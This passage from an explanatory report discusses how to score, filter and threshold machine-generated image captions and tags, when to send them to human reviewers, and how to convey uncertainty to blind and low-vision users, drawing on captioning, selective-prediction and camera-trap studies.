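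All these guarantees depend on new pictures resembling the calibration pictures so closely that the two sets couldn't be told apart if mixed together. An archive that calibrates on holiday photos and then captions engravings has no guarantee. It also loses the guarantee when the provider updates the model, and must then calibrate again.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to the average across all pictures. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pictures are unusual scenes, and 25 of those get a description with an error. If 75 of the 950 ordinary pictures also get one, the total is 100 errors, or 10%. The guarantee holds even though half of the unusual scenes have a wrong description. Li, Yan and colleagues raise the same concern about groups of patients in healthcare. A customer can calibrate separately on unusual scenes, but only with enough of them and a way to recognise new ones.

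The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the calibration labels. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of them at random, the filter became more cautious, and the share of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 77%. Labellers who consistently miss one kind of error are more dangerous, because the filter may then set its threshold too low.

### Look again before abstaining

Strict limits leave many correct captions unpublished. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) found that the model BLIP2 could answer fewer than 4% of a set of questions about pictures if they required 90% of its answers to be right. They instead propose collecting more evidence when the model is unsure.

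In one example, BLIP2 answered "two" with low confidence when asked how many colours of tile a floor had. Asked what colours the tiles were, it answered "red and white" with high confidence, which supports the first answer. To automate this check, the system has a language model write follow-up questions and the vision-language model answer them. It keeps only the confident, relevant answers, and another model judges whether they imply the original answer. For the supposed goat, useful questions would be whether the animal has horns or is wearing a collar.

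With an error limit of 10%, LLaVA-1.5's coverage rose from 25% to 45%, but its error rate rose from 8.2% to 11.3%, just over the limit. BLIP2 exceeded the limit by more, with an error rate of 14.3%, because it was overconfident and so supplied wrong evidence. The method can also require many questions, up to ten in each of up to ten rounds.

Xu and colleagues' system took a second look at doubtful claims. It enlarged five parts of the picture and kept the highest score the claim received in any view. This helps with small objects, but it can also raise the score of a false claim. If the customer keeps the threshold set before the second look was added, too many false claims pass. In their test, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of the data. The customer can fix this by running the second look on the calibration pictures too and using those scores to set the threshold.

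They then tested one object from each of 1,563 captions written by LLaVA-1.5 itself. About 21% of the objects weren't in the picture. With selective risk limited to 10%, the system could keep 34% of the claims, compared with 24% without a second look. With a limit of 5%, it could keep none. The test covered only the presence of objects, so colours, numbers and relations would need separate checks.

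### Stated confidence, and models that abstain

The easiest way to get a signal of doubt is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) compared this with other signals on questions about pictures, some of which had no valid answer. When a method used a threshold, they chose it on separate questions. The table shows some of their results for LLaVA 1.6.

| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
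|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt that encourages abstaining | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 29.2% | 48.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 29.7% | 47.4% |
| Model checks its own answer | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |

The prompt made the model decline nearly everything, including questions it could have answered. On this test, stated confidence did about as well as semantic entropy, which takes several calls to the model. Stated confidence was almost useless on another test, where the altered questions left the right answer out of the list of options. The model both answered the normal question and declined the altered one in 25.7% of cases with stated confidence, compared with 24.6% without either method and 41.3% with a threshold on word probabilities.

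*Dr. No* proposes steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it reads the prompt. Hasanov and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active when the model correctly chose "unanswerable" and others that were active when it correctly gave an answer. They then strengthened the first kind and weakened the second. The model needs no retraining, but the method requires access to its internals and a suitable autoencoder, which rules out most commercial services.

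Steering worked best when the question didn't fit the picture. When the right option was missing, it scored 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for word probabilities. A tagger whose list has "dinosaur" but not "toy" has a similar problem, so it is doubtful that steering would help there. None of these tests involved captions.

Models may be less likely to abstain because of how people grade them. Hasanov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues for this argument. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with even a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, which is better than abstaining. Training that aims at such scores therefore favours guessing. Captioning research has had the same incentive, since a captioner gained nothing by abstaining in Gurari and colleagues' tests.

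Changing the payoffs should then change the behaviour. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried this in the prompt, with factual questions and no pictures. They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. A model with probability p of being right should answer if

p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p > 0.7

They also asked the models to state their confidence and added principles to the prompt, such as not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence did slightly better, with 32% wrong. For the other two models, the full prompt did better than selecting answers by stated confidence.

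Better grading can't remove confident errors by itself, because it affects only how a model acts on its uncertainty, and a model that makes a confident error has little of it. If a model gives "goat" a probability of 0.9, its expected score for answering is 0.8 points, so it will answer under this scheme too.

Confidence can also change while the answer stays the same. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested seven measures of confidence from inside four models, including word probabilities. On normal pictures, the typical AUROC was between 72% and 83%. Tiny deliberate changes to the pictures left every answer identical but lowered it to 9% or less, meaning that wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. Ordinary photos don't contain such changes, but a service that accepts pictures from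 strangers shouldn't rely on a confidence threshold to stop abuse.

### Detect unfamiliar pictures

Every method described so far examines the caption or the model that wrote it. A detector of unfamiliar pictures examines only the picture, so it can raise doubt even when the caption's score is high. This assumes that a score is less trustworthy on pictures unlike those used to test it.

A simple detector for unfamiliar pictures uses an image encoder such as CLIP to turn each calibration picture into a list of numbers. It does the same for a new picture and measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest calibration picture. If that distance is greater than the same measurement for 95% of the calibration pictures, the system defers to a person. This takes one pass through a small network and no access to the captioning service.

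The earlier invented test shows what such a detector could add. Of the 600 published captions, 33 were wrong, including 12 of the 20 for unusual scenes. Suppose the detector flags 14 of the 20 unusual pictures, including 9 with wrong captions, and 29 ordinary pictures, including one with a wrong caption. The service then publishes 557 captions with 23 errors, and the selective risk falls from 5.5% to 4.1%. Reviewers get 43 more captions, 10 of them wrong.

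Real detectors may do worse on the scenes that matter most here, because a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder looks much like a pirate with a parrot, and an empty green hillside is a familiar picture. Distance is better at picking out new kinds of picture, such as X-rays in a collection of holiday photos, but it also flags pictures that the service describes correctly. The customer should therefore test whether the detector separates right captions from wrong ones, not just whether it recognises engravings.

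Those who control the model can instead train it to abstain. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, Dancette and colleagues (2023) trained models that answer questions about pictures to abstain on inputs unlike their training data. A distance check is easier to add to a purchased service, and it also gives some warning when new pictures have become unlike those used to establish a conformal guarantee.

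### Methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest object word | Word probabilities, from the service or an open captioner | One pass per caption with a separate captioner | Wrong words that the language prior makes probable |
| Comparison with a blank picture | Word probabilities for a chosen text | One or two passes per caption | Left and right; objects the model misperceives |
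| Several captions from one model | Text only | Several calls, plus comparing meanings | Errors the model repeats |
| Captions from several models | Text only | One call per model, plus comparing meanings | Errors the models share |
| Yes-or-no check of each claim | Text; probabilities of "yes" and "no" if possible | One call per claim, plus splitting | Omissions; mistakes the checker shares |
| Conformal filtering | Any claim score | Several hundred marked pictures, and again after each model change | Pictures unlike the calibration set; high error rates in small groups |
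| Second look | A confidence score for each claim or answer | Five crops, or up to 100 questions | Confident but wrong evidence; thresholds set before the second look |
| Stated confidence | Text only | Almost none | Errors the model has no doubt about |
| Steering to abstain | Model internals and a sparse autoencoder | Finding the features; little afterwards | Cases where the right option is missing |
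| Unfamiliar-picture detector | The picture only | One pass through an image encoder | Familiar objects in unusual combinations |

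## Set the point at which a caption goes to a person

Even with a score that ranks captions well, a customer still has to choose the score below which captions aren't published. Chow gave the classic answer, now called the reject option, in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should withhold its answer when the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from withholding. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error has a loss of 1 and withholding has a loss of 0.2, so the system should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

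Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to withholding a caption. Sending the caption to a reviewer needs a penalty with two parts, one for the reviewer's time and one for the chance that the caption is still wrong after review. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for consulting an expert in the same way, as a weighted term for the expert's errors plus a fixed term.

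### Work out the threshold from costs

Let p be the calibrated probability that a caption is right, C the cost of a wrong caption reaching a reader, c the cost of one review, and r the share of captions that are still wrong after review. The expected costs are:

publish: (1 − p) × C

review: c + r × C

Publishing is cheaper when (1 − p) × C < c + r × C. Dividing by C and rearranging gives

p > 1 − r − c/C

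Suppose a review costs 0.50 (about 100 seconds of work at 18 an hour), an error costs 5, and reviewers are wrong 4% of the time. The threshold is 1 − 0.04 − 0.50/5 = 0.86. At that probability, publishing costs 0.14 × 5 = 0.70 on average, and review costs 0.50 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.70.

The 0.86 is a probability of being right, so it can't be compared with an uncalibrated score. In the earlier invented test of 1,000 captions, those scoring around 0.5 were right 80% of the time, and those around 0.7 were right 92% of the time. A straight line between those points reaches 86% at a score of 0.6, so 0.6 is the threshold to put in the configuration file.

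Even a calibrated score is only an estimate. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data and therefore inexact. A customer with marked captions can check the formula by adding up what each threshold would have cost for those captions.

| Threshold | Published | Errors published | Cost of those errors | Reviewed | Cost of review | Total |
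|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 1,000 | 177 | 885 | 0 | 0 | 885 |
| 0.2 | 920 | 121 | 605 | 80 | 56 | 661 |
| 0.4 | 800 | 73 | 365 | 200 | 140 | 505 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 33 | 165 | 400 | 280 | 445 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 9 | 45 | 700 | 490 | 535 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

Review costs 0.70 per caption, including the cost of reviewers' own mistakes. A threshold of 0.6 has the lowest cost, about half that of publishing every caption without review. It still leaves about 49 wrong captions, 33 that nobody reviewed and 16 that reviewers got wrong.

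The cost of an error, C, is the hardest of these figures to estimate, but a rough value is often enough. Captions that scored from 0.4 to 0.6 were wrong 20% of the time, so reviewing them is worthwhile if 0.20 × C is more than 0.50 + 0.04 × C, that is, if C is more than 3.13. Repeating this calculation for each score band gives the best threshold for any error cost.

| Cost of an error | Best threshold |
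|---|---|
| below 0.76 | publish everything |
| 0.76 to 1.39 | 0.2 |
| 1.39 to 3.13 | 0.4 |
| 3.13 to 12.50 | 0.6 |
| above 12.50 | 0.8 |

A manager who thinks an error costs 5 and a colleague who thinks it costs 10 can therefore agree on 0.6.

Some customers won't want to assign a cost to misleading a blind reader. They can instead limit the selective risk and publish as many captions as the limit allows. Franc and colleagues prove that this leads to the same kind of rule, which ranks outputs by expected error and cuts the list at one point. The limit still implies something about the cost of an error. In this test, a 10% limit allows a threshold of 0.4, which is the best choice only if that cost is below 3.13.

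Strict limits also cost correct answers: the 90% requirement that Srinivasan and colleagues set for BLIP2 withheld 94% of them.

### When an error could poison someone

Suppose the pictures show medicine labels and an error costs 500. The formula gives 1 − 0.04 − 0.001 = 0.959, and it can't exceed 0.96 while reviewers are wrong 4% of the time. Captions in the top band are right 97% of the time, which is above 0.959, so under the rule the system publishes them. Reviewing everything would cost 20,500, compared with 18,850 for a threshold of 0.8, because the reviewers would make more mistakes on the top band than the service did.

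Better review solves this problem. If a more careful check costs 1.00 per caption and leaves only 1% wrong, the threshold rises to 0.988, which no band reaches, so every caption goes to a person. This costs 6,000 in total, compared with 8,700 for a threshold of 0.8. The total is also less than a third of what it was with the cheaper review, even though each check costs twice as much.

The difference between 3% and 4% is also too small to rely on. Nine errors in 300 captions gives only a rough estimate, and reviewers may make fewer mistakes on the easy pictures that tend to score high. A customer for whom a wrong caption could be dangerous should measure the reviewers' error rate on high-scoring captions separately.

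None of this helps someone who is holding the bottle and needs an answer now. For that person, the system can only publish or abstain, so Chow's original rule applies. If the inconvenience of abstaining is rated 2 and the harm of an error 500 on the same scale, the system should describe the label only when its probability of being right is above 1 − 2/500, or 99.6%. The service in the invented test would have to abstain on every label.

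### When there are too few reviewers

The threshold with the lowest total cost in the first table sends 400 captions to reviewers. If they have time for only 200, the customer can send them the 200 with the lowest scores. Those contain 104 of the 177 errors, whereas a random 200 would contain about 35. Reviewing them gives a total cost of 505, compared with about 848 for a random 200.

On the same figures, the next 200 captions, those scoring from 0.4 to 0.6, cost 200 if the service publishes them and 140 if people review them. It would be worth paying extra reviewers up to 0.80 per caption.

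Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, study this kind of limit and trace its solution to a 1957 paper by Chow. Their method uses unlabelled examples to decide how much to withhold. Similarly, a captioning customer can sort last month's scores and find the one that 20% of captions fall below. The customer doesn't have to mark those captions first, but does need marked captions to find out what the limit achieves.

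The customer also needs a rule for captions tied at the cut-off. A model that rates its confidence in whole numbers out of 10 might score 150 captions below 8 and 300 at exactly 8. With time for 200 reviews, the customer should send reviewers all 150 and 50 chosen at random from the 300. Franc and colleagues' optimal rule similarly allows a random choice at the cut-off.

A serious weakness of a fixed budget is that it sends the same share of captions to people even when more of them are wrong. If an archive adds 5,000 engravings in a week and the service describes most of them badly, under a 20% budget the service still publishes 4,000 captions. With a fixed threshold, the queue would grow instead if the scores fell, and staff would see that there was a problem. A customer can use the budget for normal weeks and stop automatic publishing when the share of low scores jumps.

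### Thresholds relative to the best tag

A tagger returns several scores for each picture, so a customer can also compare them with one another. Iranmanesh and Rogers (2022), in *Tagging the Mead Art Museum Collection*, did this at Amherst College with Google Cloud Vision and 21,996 pictures of artworks. They found that a fixed threshold "seemed ineffective", so they instead kept the tags within 0.15 of the highest score in each response. A tag needed at least 0.80 to stay if the best tag scored 0.95, but only 0.45 if the best scored 0.60.

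This adapts to pictures whose scores are all low, as they may be for prints and paintings. But it always keeps the highest-scoring tag, however low the score, so it can't identify pictures that should go to a person. For a Japanese woodblock print of an owl, Google's tags included "cats" and "animals". The filter kept "cats" and removed "animals", even though "animals" was correct.

A relative threshold is therefore a way to shorten a list of tags. A customer who uses one should also set a minimum for the top score and send any picture whose top score is below it to a reviewer.

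### Separate thresholds for different uses

Under Microsoft's guidance, content may go to "straight-through processing" or to a person, depending on its confidence value. The guidance gives no formula for weighing errors, but its two examples show how the threshold depends on the use. A photo-sharing app might prefer a high threshold for tags because wrong ones spoil its search results. An insurer processing claims might prefer a low one to avoid missing anything relevant, and have a reviewer flag the wrong tags.

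Thresholds can also differ within one service. Wildlife Insights (2020), a platform for pictures from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras), required 65% confidence to name a species and 95% to call a picture empty. When no species reached 65%, the platform added up the scores within each broader group and showed the first group whose total reached 65%. If "lion" had 40% and "leopard" 35%, it could report a big cat with 75%. A captioning system could likewise write "an animal" when neither "goat" nor "dog" scores high enough, instead of sending the caption to a person.

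*Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, a camera-trap study in Kenya, shows how far apart such thresholds can be. The researchers looked at every picture with at least a 0.10 probability of containing a person or vehicle, and removed those that had one. They accepted a picture as containing an animal when the probability was at least 0.98.

Hendrickx and colleagues say separate thresholds are useful when scores are more reliable for some inputs than others, or when some mistakes are more serious than others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) likewise proposes a threshold for each class, because errors in the estimated probabilities make Chow's single threshold suboptimal. However, each extra threshold needs its own marked examples.

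In the invented test, at a threshold of 0.6, the service published captions for 20 unusual scenes, and 12 were wrong. Publishing those 20 captions cost 60, and reviewing them would have cost 14. Sending every unusual scene to a person would therefore reduce the total cost from 445 to 399, if the system could recognise them all. The imperfect detector in the earlier example flagged 43 of the published pictures, 10 of which had wrong captions, so using it would reduce the total only to about 425.

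### Pictures that always go to a person

Some pictures should go to a reviewer whatever their score. The Applied Ecologist's *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests* (2026) suggests having people check rare species and priority zones as well as uncertain classifications. Microsoft advises human oversight when the output could affect whether someone receives a benefit. A publisher of alt text might also send reviewers pictures of medicines, banknotes and safety instructions, and any collection that the service hasn't been tested on.

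A rule for sending captions to a person shouldn't depend on the caption alone. If it searches captions for "medicine" or "chemical", it will miss the bottle of dishwasher liquid that a model described as green tea. Better triggers are where the picture came from, what the user is trying to do, and any text that a separate program reads on the package. A tagger can help if its threshold is very low, like the 0.10 used for people and vehicles in Kenya.

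A system can also use facts from outside the picture to overrule a high score. Wildlife Insights stopped suggesting species that don't live in the country where the camera was, which removed at least 15% of the model's errors on average. Similarly, an archive could send a caption to a reviewer if the caption mentions a mobile phone in a photo dated 1920.

### Send pictures where people do better

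The cost rule above assumes that a reviewer is equally accurate on every picture, but a picture that is hard for the machine may be just as hard for the person. Learning to defer takes into account how likely each is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if only accuracy matters, the system should defer when the person is more likely to be right than the machine.

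Suppose a service captions 100 pictures of each kind below, and reviewers have time for 100 of the 300.

| Pictures | Right captions from the machine | Right captions from a reviewer | Errors removed by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 90 | 97 | 7 |
| Old farm tools | 70 | 95 | 25 |
| Beetles, by species | 50 | 45 | −5 |

Without review, there are 90 errors. If the scores are calibrated, a rule that sends the least certain captions to reviewers first will mostly send beetles. Sending all 100 beetles raises the total to 95 errors, because the reviewers identify beetles less accurately than the machine does. Sending the farm tools instead lowers the total to 65. The beetles need a specialist or a more general caption, such as "a beetle".

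If q is the probability that the reviewer is right, a review is worth its cost when (q − p) × C > c. At the earlier prices, the reviewer's probability of being right must be more than 10 percentage points higher than the machine's, so only the farm tools qualify for review.

Mozannar and Sontag build this comparison into the training of a classifier. They add one output, "defer", to the usual list of labels, and train the network to minimise

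−ln P(right label) − m × ln P(defer)

where m is 1 if the person labelled the training picture correctly and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, only choosing the right label reduces the loss. When the person was right, deferring reduces it too. Training the two decisions together also lets a small model leave some pictures to people and concentrate on the rest, instead of learning all of them badly.

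They tested the method on small photos in ten classes, with a simulated reviewer based on the labels that about 50 people had given each picture. The reviewer was right on 95.2% of pictures overall, but on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. The combined system was right on 96.3%. A simpler approach, which estimated the machine's and the person's confidence separately and chose the higher, was right on 95.1%, no better than the person alone. But the combined system sent 48% of the pictures to the person, compared with 21% for the simpler approach, and the results don't account for that extra work.

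Deferral can also make a system less fair. In another of their tests, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the simulated reviewer, but it grew to 45 points when the simpler approach divided the work between the classifier and the reviewer. A customer should therefore check the errors for each group both before and after review.

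Someone who buys captions can't retrain the service but can still use the idea. They need a record of how often reviewers are right on each kind of picture, which requires a second person to check some of the reviewers' work. These experiments used fixed labels, so the benefit for free-form captions hasn't been tested yet.

### Camera traps as a test case

Wildlife research has used confidence thresholds on a large scale. *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) used 3.2 million pictures from the Serengeti in Tanzania, 75% of which volunteers had labelled as empty. One network detected whether a picture contained an animal, and a group of nine networks then identified the species from a list of 48.

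The aim was to match the volunteers, who agreed with experts on 96.6% of species. The networks were right 94.9% of the time without a threshold. With a threshold of 43%, they reached 96.6% on the 97.2% of animal pictures that remained. Simple subtraction shows that about 64% of the answers below the threshold were wrong, so the score was picking out the right pictures. The share of all the data that the system could handle automatically was

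75% + 0.972 × 25% = 99.3%

The researchers estimated that this would save more than 17,000 hours of work. Counting the animals was harder. Matching the volunteers' 90% accuracy required a threshold of 79%, so the machine could handle only 44.5% of the animal pictures.

The 99.3% figure assumes that volunteers were as accurate at spotting empty pictures as at naming species, because no experts had labelled the empty pictures. The first network was 96.8% accurate. If it was equally accurate on pictures with and without animals, it would have discarded about 24,000 of the 757,000 animal pictures as empty, and no reviewer would have seen them. The networks also did worse on rare species.

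SpeciesNet, a more recent Google model, names a species for 83% of pictures and is right on 94.5% of those, according to Google Research's *Where wild things roam*. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game uses it to sort pictures, but experts still make the final check, according to Google's *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*.

Researchers at Washington State University and Google ran SpeciesNet without any human review on pictures from Washington state, Montana and Guatemala, according to the university's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026). Their conclusions about where animals live and what influences this matched those from expert labels in roughly 85% to 90% of cases. Rare and easily confused species remained a problem.

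That result doesn't justify publishing alt text without review. The wildlife models combine repeated sightings of a species, so one wrong label among many may do little harm. But a blind reader usually gets only one caption for a picture, with no later caption to correct it.

### Errors that score high

No score threshold catches the errors that score high. In the invented test, nine wrong captions scored 0.8 or more, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the 291 correct captions in that range. Reviewing all 300 would cost 210, while the nine errors cost 45, and reviewers who are wrong 4% of the time would leave 12 mistakes.

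Adjusting the threshold may not help with unfamiliar pictures either. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) tuned the confidence thresholds of a model for British wildlife on 4,626 pictures, then tested the model on pictures from unfamiliar sources. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 88.9%, but a measure that weights every species equally fell from 0.850 to 0.837. These thresholds decided which detections to accept, not which pictures to send to people. Still, the study traced the model's remaining disadvantage against a rival to mistakes such as confusing one species with another, rather than to its thresholds.

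## Decide what users are told when the system is unsure

A threshold determines which captions a service publishes, but not what users get when a caption is withheld. A user may reach a picture before a reviewer does, and many services have no reviewer. Suppose a service generates the caption "a dinosaur on a surfboard" for a surfing photo, with a score well below the threshold. The service has six main options for what to give the user.

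| Option | What the user might hear | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish with a hedge | "This may be wrong, but it could be a dinosaur on a surfboard" | Keeps all the detail | Users may ignore the warning, or reject a correct caption |
| Make a broader statement | "Something green on a surfboard" | More likely to be true | May leave out what the user needs |
| Give only well-supported tags | "Surfboard, sea, outdoor" | Each tag has its own score | Doesn't show that anything is missing |
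| Ask for another photo | "The top of the picture is cut off. Tilt the phone up" | Can remove the cause of the doubt | Works only if the user is taking the picture |
| Say nothing | No description | Can't mislead | Excludes the user from the content |
| Promise a person's answer | "A person will describe this picture by tomorrow" | People can often tell what the machine can't | Takes time and money, and someone else sees the picture |

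A broader statement has to cover the likely alternatives. "An object on a board" fits the toy dinosaur but describes a surfer in a baggy wetsuit poorly. Tran and colleagues' vaguer captions were rated higher than the doubtful ones they replaced. However, MacLeod and colleagues point out that the raters were sighted people looking at the pictures. A blind reader may value "this image is about water" less.

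Tags have a similar drawback. According to MacLeod and colleagues, earlier research found that blind people prefer full sentences to keywords, but Facebook chose keywords for its automatic descriptions to prioritize accuracy.

An empty description can also be ambiguous. Web authors mark decorative pictures with empty alt text, and screen readers skip them. If a service leaves the text empty because it is unsure, a blind reader may never learn that there was a picture. With "No reliable description available", the reader at least knows the picture exists and can ask someone about it.

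### Hedge the caption

MacLeod and colleagues tested hedges in two studies. In the first, six blind Twitter users went through 14 tweets with pictures that Microsoft's service had captioned. Some of the captions included confidence phrases like CaptionBot's. Four captions were completely wrong and four others left out something important. The researchers explained the phrases and warned the participants that some captions would be wrong.

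The warnings had little effect. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, participants tended to invent a story connecting the two. One tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people, and its caption wrongly described a person with a tennis racquet. One man concluded that the picture showed a tennis player who might be gay. A woman who rated her trust in captions at 50% said she normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, but would probably have shared Hillary Clinton's tweet, thinking it showed a skateboarder.

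The second study was an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people in the United States. Each person rated ten tweets with captions in one of four wordings. For a caption with a score of 0.80, the openings were:

| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "There's an 80% chance" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" |
| Words | "I'm really confident" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong" |

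Four of the captions fitted their tweets well and four fitted badly. When the wording stressed being right instead of being wrong, average trust in the badly fitting captions rose from 1.8 to 2.0 out of 3, but ratings of how much they helped people understand the picture fell from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. For the captions that fitted well, the same change raised the helpfulness rating from 3.8 to 4.0 and made no significant difference to trust. Numbers and words did about equally well.

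MacLeod and colleagues therefore recommend wording that stresses the possibility of error. But the effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the statistical tests appear to have treated about 400 ratings as independent when each person gave four.

The choice of captions also limits what the experiment can show. All four badly fitting captions were wrong, so we don't know whether the hedge would also lead people to reject a correct but odd caption, such as one for the toy dinosaur. Two of the four well-fitting captions were wrong too. One described otters as a bear, and the other described pasta with pesto as a plate of food with broccoli. Readers need the most help with errors that sound plausible, but the hedge made the well-fitting captions seem slightly more helpful.

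No wording of a hedge can warn people about a confident error if the system's confidence score determines how strong the hedge is. For example, the service captioned a photo of an alligator on a golf course as a horse in a field, with 98% confidence. Participants who were supposed to get a verbal warning about errors instead heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

### Show where models disagree

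Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to convey uncertainty without a score. They had three models describe each picture three times. Another model then combined the nine descriptions into one text that included the alternatives, such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta", and wrote a short summary of agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned.

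Fifteen blind or low-vision people tested this on nine difficult pictures, using each format for three pictures. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion.

| Format | Doubtful claims reported per picture | Correctly reported as wrong or speculative, in total | False alarms, in total | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
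| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined text and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

People reported 4.9 times as many doubtful claims with the combined format as with a single description, but they weren't necessarily 4.9 times better at finding errors, because nine descriptions contain more claims, and so probably more errors, than one. Chen and colleagues counted the errors people found but didn't report what share of all errors this was. Every picture was difficult, so the study also can't show whether the format would make people distrust good descriptions of easy pictures.

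Some false alarms occurred because participants treated an omission as a disagreement. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some models had included it. An interface should therefore show whether the models gave conflicting colours, such as two "red" and one "pink", or only one model gave a colour.

Eleven of the 15 liked the summary best. Thirteen found the full list too much to take in, since a screen reader user has to remember each description while listening to the next. They disagreed about how to express the level of support. Five preferred the number of answers from each model, four preferred percentages, and four wanted no indicator. Only two chose phrases such as "moderately supported", which several others called ambiguous or confusing. Given this disagreement, it makes sense to let users choose whether and how the level of support is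 shown.

If a service hedges some captions, users may take the absence of a hedge as a sign of accuracy. One participant in the study judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", yet that chart's descriptions were among those with the most factual errors. Agreement between models can mislead users in the same way if the models share an error.

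### Ask for another photo, or for a person

A blind person with a phone can often give the system a better picture. Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Say It My Way* with 11 blind users of Be My AI, which describes photos and answers follow-up questions. It is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The participants used Be My AI in one laboratory session and then in daily life for ten days, producing 418 interactions, 363 of them outside the laboratory.

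*AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users* (Mirchandani, October 2026) apparently covers the same study and emphasizes the app's long answers. In a typical conversation during daily use, the app produced 160 words and the user 10.

In about 16% of the everyday interactions, the first photo didn't contain the information the user needed, or the app couldn't read it. Taking more photos solved the problem in about two thirds of these cases, so it is worth asking the user for another.

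The request has to be specific, however. Be My AI gave general advice, such as keeping the room well lit and the camera steady, when the usual problem was focus or framing. One woman photographed a bottle from many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture, but still failed. Another participant wanted prompts like the iPhone camera's "centered" and "tilt left". A useful message describes the fault and the movement that would correct it, such as "The label is cut off on the right. Turn the bottle a little to the left."

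Models may have had few chances to learn how to tell users to fix a bad photo. Gurari and colleagues told the people who captioned VizWiz photos not to describe problems with image quality, so a model can learn little about this from those captions.

Sometimes the best answer is that the object isn't there. A participant looking for her TV remote wanted the app just to say it couldn't see one, so that she could quickly photograph somewhere else, but it described everything in view.

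If another photo doesn't help, the system can offer to connect the user with a person. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions for Proactive Visual Interpretations*, a 2025 paper, includes instructions that its researchers extracted from Be My AI. They require the model to suggest the "Call a volunteer" button whenever it isn't sure its answer is correct.

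That is a sensible rule for low-confidence errors, but a confident error won't trigger it. Some of the Maryland participants accepted wrong answers about microwave controls and washing machine knobs, which they couldn't easily check. Others noticed errors only because they already knew roughly what the answer should be. One knew that a bag of salad couldn't have expired in February 2024. Another doubted a price of $699.90 for a dog bed and asked whether it was really $69.99. The app then gave the right price, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had processed the picture again or just repeated the price he suggested.

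Users in the study reported success in 83% of the interactions where they asked short follow-up questions. But a user who believes a wrong answer will usually report success, so the share of correct answers may have been lower.

### How blind people check descriptions, and what they miss

Blind users already have ways to check what they hear. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) examined how they verify results from apps for tasks such as reading and cooking. Chen and colleagues list the common methods: comparing several apps, photographing an object from another angle, using touch or other senses, and asking a sighted person. A user can feel whether a bottle is round or square, but touch doesn't help with a picture on a website.

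How much a description is worth checking depends on what the person plans to do with the photo. In *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences of People with Visual Impairments* (2018), a week-long diary study of Facebook photo sharing, the descriptions helped participants recall memories and organise their photos. But participants didn't fully trust them when choosing a photo to post, and still preferred a sighted person's help.

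Everyday use can also involve danger. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues report that a 2024 diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that people often used scene-description apps to avoid dangerous or unwanted objects. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran another two-week diary study in 2026, with 20 blind or low-vision people and an app based on GPT-4o. According to A11y Paradise, a site that summarises accessibility research, the app began with a one-sentence description and left the details for follow-up questions. A warning is also harder to miss in a short first answer than in a 160-word paragraph.

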